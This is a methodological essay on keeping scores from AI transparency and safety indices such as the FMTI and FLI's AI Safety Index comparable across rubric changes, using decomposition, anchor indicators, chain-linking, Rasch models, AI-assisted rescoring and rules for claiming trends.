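The left-hand bracket is the change in practice, measured with the new rubric for both years. The right-hand bracket is the effect of changing the rubric, with practice held at its year 1 level. In the example, the fall of 1.50 points combines a rise of 0.25 from practice and a fall of 1.75 from the rubric. Cedar's score fell by two points even though it disclosed the same things in both years.

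The same change can also be split by marking year 2 practice with the old rubric:

R₂(P₂) − R₁(P₁) = [R₁(P₂) − R₁(P₁)] + [R₂(P₂) − R₁(P₂)]

Changes in practice now account for 0.75 points of the fall, and the change of rubric accounts for the other 0.75. The two splits differ even on whether disclosure improved. Ash stopped making two disclosures that only the old rubric covers, and Birch started making two that only the new rubric covers. Companies therefore disclosed less of what the old rubric covers and slightly more of what the new one covers.

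Demographers have long used such splits. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* describes how Kitagawa divided the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to age-specific rates and a part due to age composition. One population may have a higher death rate because people of each age die more often, or because a larger share of its people are old. Changing an index's indicators is like changing the age mix, since it changes how much each part counts towards the total. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* gives a version that, like the first formula above, changes the composition first and then measures the difference in rates at the new composition.

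*Decomposing Current Mortality Differences Into Initial Differences and Differences in Trends* reports that the order of the steps makes only a minor difference in that kind of mortality analysis. The order matters more for an index that replaces most of its indicators, because companies can improve on the new topics while getting worse on the old ones.

Kitagawa's three-part version keeps the disagreement visible. In the example it gives −0.75 for practice under the old rubric, −1.75 for the rubric at year 1 practice, and +1.00 for the interaction between them. The usual alternative is to average the two orders:

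Practice = ½ × {[R₂(P₂) − R₂(P₁)] + [R₁(P₂) − R₁(P₁)]}

This gives −0.25 for practice and, by the matching formula, −1.25 for the rubric. The calculation is a two-factor Shapley decomposition, named after a method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. *Decoupling Inequality and Stratification in the American Wealth Distribution, 1989–2022* uses the same formula to separate the effects of housing and other wealth. *Ruminant Species Composition and Reported Methane Intensity in Global Milk Production* explains that the method splits the interaction equally and leaves no remainder.

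Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice of order, but −0.25 doesn't describe what happened under either rubric. An index that publishes the average should also publish both splits. When the splits have opposite signs, as here, the fairest summary is that the direction of change depends on which disclosures the reader cares about.

Rescoring requires evidence on the other rubric's indicators. Suppose four companies are each judged on six new indicators, but the year 1 documents don't settle 6 of those 24 judgments, and the scorers gave no points for them. If the companies had met all six, the year 1 average under the new rubric would have been 5.75, not 4.25. The change in the companies' practices could therefore be anywhere from −1.25 to +0.25 points. Publishing that range is more honest than treating every missing answer as a refusal to disclose.

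Marking the FMTI's 2025 reports with the old rubric would be easier than marking the 2024 reports with the new one. Where the new rubric is stricter about the same topic, a response written for it will often answer the old question too. For example, the 2025 indicator on basic model properties covers five facts that used to earn separate points, so a company's response should show which of the five it disclosed. The 2025 reports would have gaps on topics the team dropped, such as the copyright status of training data.

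The same people should score both sets of evidence, preferably without seeing the original scores. Any difference in strictness between the old and new scorers then rightly counts as part of the change in rubric. This would also work for the AI Safety Index, even though it has no indicator scores, because its current reviewers could regrade the evidence from an earlier edition.

### Scores on the anchors alone

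An anchor score is the share of anchor indicators for which a company earned the point. In the example, the companies together earned 9 of 16 anchor points in year 1 and 8 of 16 in year 2, so the average anchor score fell from 56 to 50 out of 100. This calculation requires only the published results for each indicator. A change in anchor scores reflects a change in overall disclosure only if the anchors are typical of the other indicators.

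The anchor indicators are not typical here. The anchor score fell, but the companies gained points on the new indicators, and rescoring with the new rubric showed a small improvement. A reader could not have known this from the anchor results alone.

A paired test can show whether the fall is larger than chance would easily produce. It ignores every indicator on which a company's result stayed the same, and compares the number of points lost, L, with the number gained, G. The McNemar test uses the statistic

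(L − G)² / (L + G)

A value above about 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if each change were equally likely to be a loss or a gain. When there are fewer than 20 changes, *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* recommends calculating the probability directly, as if each change were a coin toss. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports that this exact calculation tends to be too cautious, and that a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, performs well.

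Ash and Elm each lost one anchor point and Birch gained one. The mid-p value for these changes is about 0.63, which is no evidence of a general decline. Even five losses and no gains would be borderline evidence, with a mid-p value of 0.03 and an exact p-value of 0.06.

The FMTI's nine anchors and nine returning companies give 81 pairs of results. If 20 of those pairs had changed between 2024 and 2025, at least 15 would have to be losses for the test to show a decline at the 5% level. That would be a net loss of 10 points out of 81, or about 12 on a scale of 100, so the test could miss a smaller decline that readers would still care about.

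Even this is optimistic, because the test treats the 81 pairs as independent, and a single decision can affect several points. Meta, for example, lost several points by not publishing a technical report for Llama 4. A safer test counts companies instead of points, and it reaches the 5% level only if at least eight of the nine anchor scores move in the same direction. The FMTI's total scores had seven falls and two rises, a pattern that gives a mid-p value of 0.11.

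An individual company's anchor score is even less reliable. With nine anchors, each is worth 11 points out of 100. At the FMTI's usual rate of disagreement, the two scorers would initially disagree on roughly one anchor per company. If a coin toss settled each dispute, a company's anchor score would have to change by two indicators, or 22 points, to exceed scoring noise, compared with about 5 points on the full rubric. The average anchor score for all nine companies would have to change by about 6 points.

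### How many anchors are enough?

Educational researchers have studied how to link scores mainly for exams where different groups of students take different versions. Anchor questions, which appear in both versions, show how much of the difference in scores comes from the students and how much from the other questions. In an AI index, indicators that stay the same in both editions would separate changes in disclosure from changes in the rubric.

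More anchors generally help. Ricker and von Davier (2007), in *The Impact of Anchor Test Length on Equating Results*, found that bias tended to increase as the anchor test got shorter. Benton and Carroll compared 69 methods on data from 1,000 real exams, splitting each exam into two overlapping versions to check each method against the true relationship between them. Shared questions made up 18% to 40% of each version. The FMTI's nine anchors make up 9% of its rubric, half the smallest share in that study.

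The benefit of extra anchors depends on how many people take the test. For one traditional method, Benton and Carroll report that raising the overlap from 18% to 40% cut the typical error from 6.5% to 3.3% of the available marks when 2,000 students took each version and the groups differed greatly in ability. With 50 students per version, the error fell only from 8.1% to 6.8%. When the groups were equally able, the number of anchors hardly mattered. An AI index can't rely on the groups being equal, because that would mean assuming disclosure had not changed, and readers want to find out whether it has.

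The choice of anchors matters as well as their number. According to Laukaityte and Wiberg (2024), in *Impacts of Differences in Group Abilities and Anchor Test Features*, early researchers wanted the anchors to be a miniature of the whole test, with the same mix of content and the same average and spread of difficulty. Later studies found that the spread need not match, and that medium-difficulty questions sometimes work better.

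The FMTI's anchors probably don't cover enough of the index's content. The likely candidates cover how companies train and update models, how people use them, what behavior companies permit, and perhaps computing power. None covers capabilities, risks, safeguards built into the model or the sources of training data, which together account for 26 of the 100 indicators in 2025. A company could therefore publish far more about its risk assessments without raising its score on the anchors.

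The surviving indicators are not a random selection, either. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they might raise thresholds or add indicators because most developers already satisfied many of the existing ones. If the team mainly revised the indicators on which companies had done well, the surviving ones would be a poor measure of how much companies had improved before the revision.

The anchor score is still worth publishing if readers understand that it covers only nine named topics. It is most useful as an average for the matched panel, alongside a list of the points each company gained and lost.

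### Chain-linking

Chain-linking requires one edition with scores under both rubrics. The calculation uses the old rubric for changes up to that edition and the new rubric for changes after it. Suppose the invented index scores year 2 both ways, and the average in year 3 is 5.00 under the new rubric. The linked change from year 1 to year 3 is

[R₁(P₂) − R₁(P₁)] + [R₂(P₃) − R₂(P₂)]

or (5.25 − 6.00) + (5.00 − 4.50) = −0.25. Subtracting the published averages directly would give a fall of 1.00.

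To put all three years on one chart, the publisher can convert the year 1 average to the new scale. In year 2, scores average 0.75 lower under the new rubric than under the old one, so subtracting 0.75 from the year 1 average gives 5.25. The series is then 5.25, 4.50, 5.00. The publisher can also multiply the year 1 average by the ratio of the new average to the old one in year 2, which gives 5.14. Multiplying keeps a score of zero at zero, whereas subtracting 0.75 would make it negative.

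Both versions assume that the gap between the rubrics in year 2 would have been the same in year 1. In the example it was not, since rescoring showed a gap of 1.75 in year 1. Real indices could easily have this problem, because once companies know the new indicators, they have a reason to disclose what those cover and less reason to keep disclosing what the old ones covered. By the time the publisher scores an edition under both rubrics, the new rubric may look easier than it would have if applied to the companies' earlier practices.

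Linking through an overlap edition also adds noise, because it uses four scores, each with its own scoring error, while a simple comparison uses two. If each score had the noise suggested by the FMTI's rates of disagreement, a company's total would have to change by about 7 points to stand out in a linked comparison, rather than 5 in a simple one. Every further change of rubric would add another link and more noise.

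No published edition of the FMTI has scores under both rubrics, so chain-linking isn't possible yet. If the team scored the 2025 reports with the old rubric as far as the evidence allowed, that edition could link the 2023 and 2024 scores to later ones. The link would be weaker than if the team had collected answers for both rubrics in 2025, because any answers missing for the old rubric would leave a range of possible scores.

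Testing organizations can also build a chain without a doubly scored edition, using the anchors as the middle link. Laukaityte and Wiberg describe a method that first matches scores on the old test to scores on the anchors, and then matches those to scores on the new test. Their version matches whole distributions of scores. A simpler version uses only means and standard deviations. For a company with an average score in year 1, the equivalent score under the new rubric is

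M₂ + (S₂ / s₂) × (m₁ − m₂)

M₂ and S₂ are the mean and standard deviation of the year 2 totals, m₁ and m₂ are the mean numbers of anchor points in years 1 and 2, and s₂ is the standard deviation of the year 2 anchor points. The invented data give 4.50 + (1.12 / 0.71) × (2.25 − 2.00), or about 4.9.

Rescoring put the same average at 4.25, so the estimate chained through the anchors is 0.65 too high. It is also unstable. If Birch had not gained its one anchor point in year 2, the estimate would have been 5.2, with no change to year 1. Using nine companies instead of four would give a steadier result, but the estimate would still depend on the FMTI's nine anchors, which are not representative of the rest of the rubric.

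### Item response theory

Item response theory estimates how hard each indicator is and how open each company is, and places both on the same scale. The simplest version is the Rasch model. If θ is a company's openness and b is an indicator's difficulty, the probability that the company earns the point is

exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

A company whose openness equals the indicator's difficulty has a 50% chance of earning the point. The chance rises to 73% if its openness is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher.

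The model estimates only differences between θ and b, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If an analyst fits the model to each edition separately, the two scales will have different zero points. Common-item linking uses the anchors to align the scales. If the anchors appear half a unit harder in year 2, the analyst assumes their difficulty has not changed and the companies have become half a unit less open. The analyst then subtracts half a unit from every year 2 estimate to put both years on one scale. The analyst can also fit one model to both years, with a single difficulty for each anchor. For Rasch models, Benton and Carroll found that this joint approach was consistently more accurate than fitting the years separately and aligning them afterwards.

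A rough calculation for the invented companies assumes that all the anchors are alike and all the companies are alike. Difficulty is the logarithm of the ratio of points missed to points earned, which is log(7/9), or −0.25, in year 1 and log(8/8), or 0, in year 2. The anchors look 0.25 units harder, so the companies' estimated openness fell by 0.25. This is the same fall as the drop in the anchor score from 56 to 50, expressed in different units. The model can place the six new indicators on the common scale, but only the four anchors provide evidence of change between the years.

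Estimating an indicator's difficulty requires data from many companies. For an indicator that half the companies meet, the standard error is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of companies. With the 13 companies in the 2025 FMTI, that is 0.55 units, so a typical company's chance of meeting an indicator that appears to be of medium difficulty could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. With four companies, the standard error is one unit.

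The basic calculation gives no finite difficulty for an indicator that every company meets or that no company meets. This applies to at least six of the FMTI's 2025 indicators. Wan and colleagues report that all 13 companies met four of them, including the change log, which is one of the likely anchors. They also report that no company disclosed train-test overlap or enough information for outsiders to repeat its tests of safeguards.

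The Rasch model also assumes that openness is a single quality. DeepSeek and OpenAI scored 32 and 35 in 2025, so it would give them almost the same chance of earning any given point. But DeepSeek earned 44% of the points for computing power and OpenAI none, while OpenAI earned 80% of the points for safeguards in the AI model and DeepSeek 20%. The two companies had the same result on 53 of the 100 indicators, slightly fewer than the 55 or so expected if each had earned its points on randomly chosen indicators. Some companies disclose more about how they build an AI model and others more about how they control it, and a single scale can't represent that difference.

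More flexible models can allow some indicators to distinguish between companies better than others, but they have more parameters to estimate. Benton and Carroll found that such models did well with 500 or more students per test but gave some very poor results with 50 or 100. Rasch models and simple traditional methods worked best in the smaller samples. Even the smallest sample, 50, is almost four times the number of companies in the 2025 FMTI, and the number of major developers limits how many an AI index can include.

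Their study also covers identity equating, which treats the same percentage on two tests as the same achievement. Readers do this when they compare a 58 from 2024 with a 41 from 2025 as if nothing had changed. On average across all combinations of conditions in the study, 38 of the other methods were more accurate. With 50 students, though, identity equating was roughly as accurate as the rest, because the other methods had so little data. With a dozen companies, a sophisticated link might therefore be no better than making no adjustment, which is a reason to distrust both, especially when an index has deliberately made its indicators stricter.

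### Matching the evidence

The formulas above use P for practice, but scorers see only evidence of practice, which also depends on the reporting method. Suppose Elm wrote its own report in year 1 but left the index team to search for evidence in year 2, and the team overlooked a fact that Elm still published. Rescoring would count the missing point as a change in practice, the anchor score would fall, and chain-linking would carry the error into later years. A Rasch model would give Elm a lower openness estimate for year 2 than for year 1.

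The rescoring formula would also attribute nearly all of the FMTI's 21-point rise in 2024 to changes in practice, because the indicators had stayed the same, even though the reporting method had changed.

In principle, an analyst can treat the reporting method as a third factor and average over every possible order of the factors, as *Ruminant Species Composition and Reported Methane Intensity in Global Milk Production* does for a three-factor problem. But the analyst would need a score for each of the eight combinations of two rubrics, two years and two reporting methods. Some of those scores cannot be obtained, because nobody can now find out what Mistral would have written in a 2025 report.

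A simpler solution is to compare only scores based on the same kind of evidence, such as those of the FMTI's seven repeat reporters, but this leaves out Mistral and Anthropic.

To keep them in, the team could search for public documents on all nine companies' 2024 and 2025 models and ignore what the companies wrote in their reports. The AI agent the team used in 2025 could run the same search for both years with either rubric, because it takes an indicator's definition, scoring notes and example answer as instructions. Wan and colleagues found that people still had to check its results, since it sometimes returned irrelevant material. The team would also need copies of web pages as they were in 2024, because a search today could miss documents that companies have removed or find ones they added later.

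## What would AI indices need to publish to keep scores comparable?

The publisher of an AI index could keep its scores comparable by fixing a core of about 30 indicators, reporting a separate score for that core, and revising the rest freely. If the core changes, the publisher would also need to score one edition under both the old and new rubrics. It would need to log every change to an indicator, archive the evidence, give separate results for matched companies and for each reporting method, and set a rule for when to call a change a trend. None of the three indices does all of this.

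| Practice | FMTI | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed core with its own score | No, though 9 indicators stayed the same in 2025 | No, though 35 of 37 indicators stayed in 2026 | No |
| One edition scored under both rubrics | No | No | No |
| Log of changes to each indicator | Partly: a map from old indicators to new ones | Partly: a list of new indicators and some changes in evidence | No |
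| Archived evidence | Partly: a report on each company | Partly: grading sheets and survey answers | Partly: a spreadsheet of the 2024 data |
| Results for matched companies | Yes | Yes, as a grade trend for each company | No |
| Results by reporting method | Yes, but only within 2025 | No, only a list of who answered the survey | No |
| Rule for claiming a trend | No | An arrow whenever a letter grade changes | No |

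### Choosing the core

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) proposes a core of 20 to 30 fields that every high-impact model's documentation should cover. A core of 30 of the FMTI's 100 indicators would also fall within the range of overlaps that Benton and Carroll tested on exams. It should include roughly ten indicators from each of the FMTI's three domains, since the nine that survived the 2025 revision cover too few topics. Questions with definite answers, such as how large the training data is, leave scorers less room to become stricter or more lenient.

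The FMTI team could start with its next edition by leaving 30 of the 2025 indicators unchanged. Those 30 would form a core that already has one year of scores.

The AI Safety Index has no scores for single indicators, so its core would have to be a checklist beside the grades. FLI's staff could record whether each company has, for example, published its whistleblowing policy or let outsiders test its model before release. The checklist would not show whether reviewers had become stricter, so FLI could also ask them to regrade part of the previous edition's evidence. A reviewer who graded all nine companies in all six domains would give 54 grades, and regrading two companies would add 12.

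A publisher can drop an outdated item from the core without rescoring if it also removes that item from earlier editions' core scores. Adding an item is harder because earlier editions have no score for it.

### The case against freezing criteria

Wan and colleagues had good reasons to change the FMTI's indicators. If they had kept the old ones, companies would still earn points for useless disclosures, such as the statement that a language model can generate text.

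A rubric that never changes also misses new practices, such as training on synthetic data. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its current harms domain leaves out much real-world harm, including effects on education and the concentration of power, and intends to broaden it. Broadening the domain would be worthwhile even if it made the grades harder to compare across editions.

The third objection is that companies learn to write to the template, and the longer an indicator stays the same, the more practice they get at satisfying its wording. IBM's 2025 report mirrored the format of the FMTI's example answers. This was partly a benefit, because IBM put its risk test results directly in the report instead of pointing readers to a technical paper. IBM also disclosed information on six indicators that no other company met, so its score of 95 was not due to presentation alone. But well-formatted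 answers still need checking. The risk results that Wan and colleagues quote are for Granite 3.0, whereas IBM's flagship model was Granite 3.3.

These are good arguments against freezing a whole rubric, but an index can keep a core fixed and revise the rest, much as the US runs both a main school test and a long-term trend version. The FMTI team could use all 100 indicators to rank companies in the current year and only the core to measure change. The revised part would also help detect template writing. If companies' core scores on risk rose while they did badly on new questions about the same topic, they might have learned to answer the old questions without becoming more open.

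The core would still become less useful over time, and companies would know which 30 items counted towards the trend, so the publisher should review the core every few years.

### Borrowed standards and unscored facts

An index can also borrow criteria with version numbers. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents, which they call "version 1" and expect to update. Among other things, developers must state exactly which model version they tested and how many test items they used. An index could keep scoring companies against version 1 in its core and use version 2 in its revised part. The standard comes with a reporting template and "gold standard" examples, so companies could still write to a template.

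Indices could also record what companies disclose without scoring it. If an index records that a company used 16,000 processors, later researchers can apply any rubric to that fact. Some projects already collect such information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the technical and safety features of AI agents, and Free Systems' *Model Cards* presents 28 models as trading cards that show what developers disclose and what changes between generations. Mamirov and colleagues want developers to publish their documentation in a machine-readable format, which would make such records much easier to compile.

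A table of facts probably puts less pressure on companies than a ranking, and few people would read hundreds of entries. The table would work best as a supplement to the scores.

### What would it cost to score an edition twice?

Scoring was only part of the year's work on the 2025 FMTI. According to Wan and colleagues, the team designed and reviewed the indicators from January to April, gathered evidence in May and June, and did the initial scoring in July and August. Discussions with companies, final checks and writing took the rest of the year.

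Also scoring the same companies on the old rubric would have added 1,183 judgments to each scorer's 1,300. At the same pace, this would have taken a little under two more months, but probably less because the scorers already knew the evidence.

The burden on companies is a bigger obstacle, since they had only four weeks to answer 100 questions and could request up to two more weeks. It would be safer for the index team to apply the old rubric to the evidence it already has, and to publish a range of scores where that evidence is incomplete.

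Once an index has a core set of indicators, later transitions take much less work. If the team replaced five core indicators, scoring 13 companies on both the old and new versions would add 65 judgments per scorer and five questions per company.

### How much work could an AI agent do?

In 2025, Wan and colleagues tried out an AI agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 4. For each indicator, the agent could make up to ten searches, limited to the official website of the company being scored and its pages on sites such as GitHub, and could read any PDFs it found. It returned a score of 0 or 1, the evidence with links, and a justification. The team then compared this evidence with its own findings.

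| Domain | Indicators | Agent found more | Team found more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Model | 30 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Downstream | 36 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| All | 100 | 13 | 8 |

The last two columns give the average number of indicators per company. The agent did better than the team for five of the six companies and tied on Alibaba, where each found more on 16 indicators. It did best on downstream topics, where the facts are scattered across many pages. Wan and colleagues think it did worse upstream because upstream facts tend to be in a few long documents that require careful reading. An index that relied on this agent alone would therefore have understated what companies disclose about training data and computing power.

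The human searchers' errors were mostly omissions, whereas the agent also returned false positives, so experts had to check everything it found. The team determined all the published scores itself. Even so, the agent's search was about as comprehensive as one that had taken people weeks. Newer models would probably do better.

The experiment compared the evidence that people and the agent found, not the scores they would have given. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing rescoring. The researchers rated the public documentation of 39 language models for use in the German public sector, with 21 questions per model, mostly on a three-point scale. One researcher did most of the manual scoring, and an AI agent independently scored every item. The two sets of scores differed on 27.4% of items. The researchers reviewed those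 cases, corrected errors and wrote scoring notes for recurring disagreements, which reduced the difference to 16.2%. They describe this as a measure of consistency, not accuracy, because they had revised both the notes and the manual scores during the process.

At these rates, if one person and one agent each scored the 1,183 extra FMTI items, a second person would have to settle roughly 190 to 325 disagreements. That would take about 1,400 to 1,500 human judgments in total, compared with 2,366 if two people scored everything. This method would miss any item on which the first person and the agent made the same mistake.

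Letter grades are harder to automate. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) used a language model to compare AI safety policy documents on a five-point scale. The model's scores differed from human scores by 1 to 2 points on average, although the human scorers largely agreed with one another. The paper recommends the method for drafting summaries and flagging differences for people to review. FLI could use an agent to prepare its grading sheets, but not to replace its reviewers.

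Scoring with language models costs very little, which makes it easier to apply two rubrics to the same evidence, but it does not make scores from different rubrics any more comparable. Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models for less than $3 in total by having three language models vote on how complete the documentation was. They gave xAI about 80%, while the FMTI gave it 14 out of 100 in the same month. Their rubric gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, and it does not depend on a company's answers to a questionnaire. They also reviewed the documentation for Grok 4.1, whereas the FMTI team scored Grok 3.

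Changing the agent can also cause scores to drift. If the FMTI team used a better agent next year, the new agent might find documents that the old one had missed, and scores would rise even if companies had published nothing new. To keep scores comparable, the team would also have to run the new agent on the previous year's evidence.

### A change log and an archive

Publishers should give each indicator a permanent number and never reassign it. A change log should record any change to an indicator's wording, scoring notes, example answer or source of evidence, with the reason for the change. Such an entry would have shown whether the FMTI's renamed energy indicator had also changed in scope. FLI's log would also need to cover changes to benchmark versions, survey questions and who sits on its review panel.

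Dalerci and colleagues set a good example of how to publish scores. Their public table gives the scoring notes, sources and a justification for every score, so another team could check a single judgment without repeating the whole study.

Indices need dated copies of their sources as well as links, because companies edit and delete web pages. When FLI chose companies for its 2026 edition, it saved a dated copy of the model leaderboard it used. It could do the same for the pages cited in its grading sheets.

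### When should a publisher claim a trend?

A publisher should claim a trend only if the change meets four conditions:

1. It appears when the companies, core indicators and reporting method are all the same.
2. It is larger than disagreements between scorers could easily produce.
3. It keeps the same direction when any one company is left out.
4. It continues across at least three editions.

To meet the second condition at the FMTI's 2025 rate of disagreement, a company's score on a 30-item core would have to change by at least 3 points. Under FLI's current rule, OpenAI received a downward arrow for losing 0.03 points. FLI could base a threshold on how widely reviewers' grades varied in each domain, and publish that variation without revealing who gave which grade.

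The third condition applies to claims about the industry, not to claims about a single company. The average score of the seven companies that wrote their own FMTI reports in both years fell in 2025, but this fall would not meet the condition, because the average rose when Meta was excluded. The fourth condition would stop a publisher from calling a single rise or fall a trend, though the publisher could still report the change.

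FLI's 2026 edition would have been easier to interpret if it had reported results separately for companies that answered its survey and those that didn't. The four companies that answered both of the last two surveys lost an average of 0.09 points, while the two that answered neither lost 0.33. Meta's score rose when it started answering, and xAI's fell when it stopped. These groups are too small to show how answering the survey affected scores, but the decline was concentrated among companies that had not answered the latest one.

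Publishers should put the rule next to the headline average, because others tend to repeat that figure. Half of the 2025 fall in the FMTI's average came from adding four low-scoring companies. *MÖVE* (2026), the German team's framework paper, cites the falling average and suggests that companies may be releasing models faster than they can document them, which may also be true.

### Disclosure laws and future scores

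New laws may raise some scores regardless of what companies would choose to disclose. Wan and colleagues expect the training-data summary required by the European Union's AI Act to raise FMTI scores. The summary is mandatory whether or not a developer has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Wan and colleagues say penalties begin on 2 August 2026.

A rise in scores caused by a disclosure law would be a gain in transparency, but it would not show that companies had become more willing to disclose. An index should therefore mark which indicators the law covers, for which companies and from what date, and report the core score with and without those indicators. If companies gained four points on legally required items and lost one on the others, the total would rise by three, and only the separate results would show that voluntary disclosure had fallen.

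The effect of the code of practice may be limited to a few topics. In the 2025 FMTI, companies that had signed it scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that had not, but Wan and colleagues think the code came too late to have caused this. Dalerci and colleagues collected their evidence between March and May 2026 and found that signatories scored only marginally higher. Their advantage was mostly in information about intended use and deployment, not in training data, computing power or energy. The code encourages companies to consider publishing their documentation but does not require it, so it may do little to increase disclosure on those last three topics.

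California's SB 53 matters more for the AI Safety Index, because it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and protects employees who report serious risks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. In the same period, all of them except xAI weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. If FLI's checklist recorded only whether a company had a framework, all five would get full credit. The checklist should also record what each company commits to in its framework, including whether it still pledges to pause.
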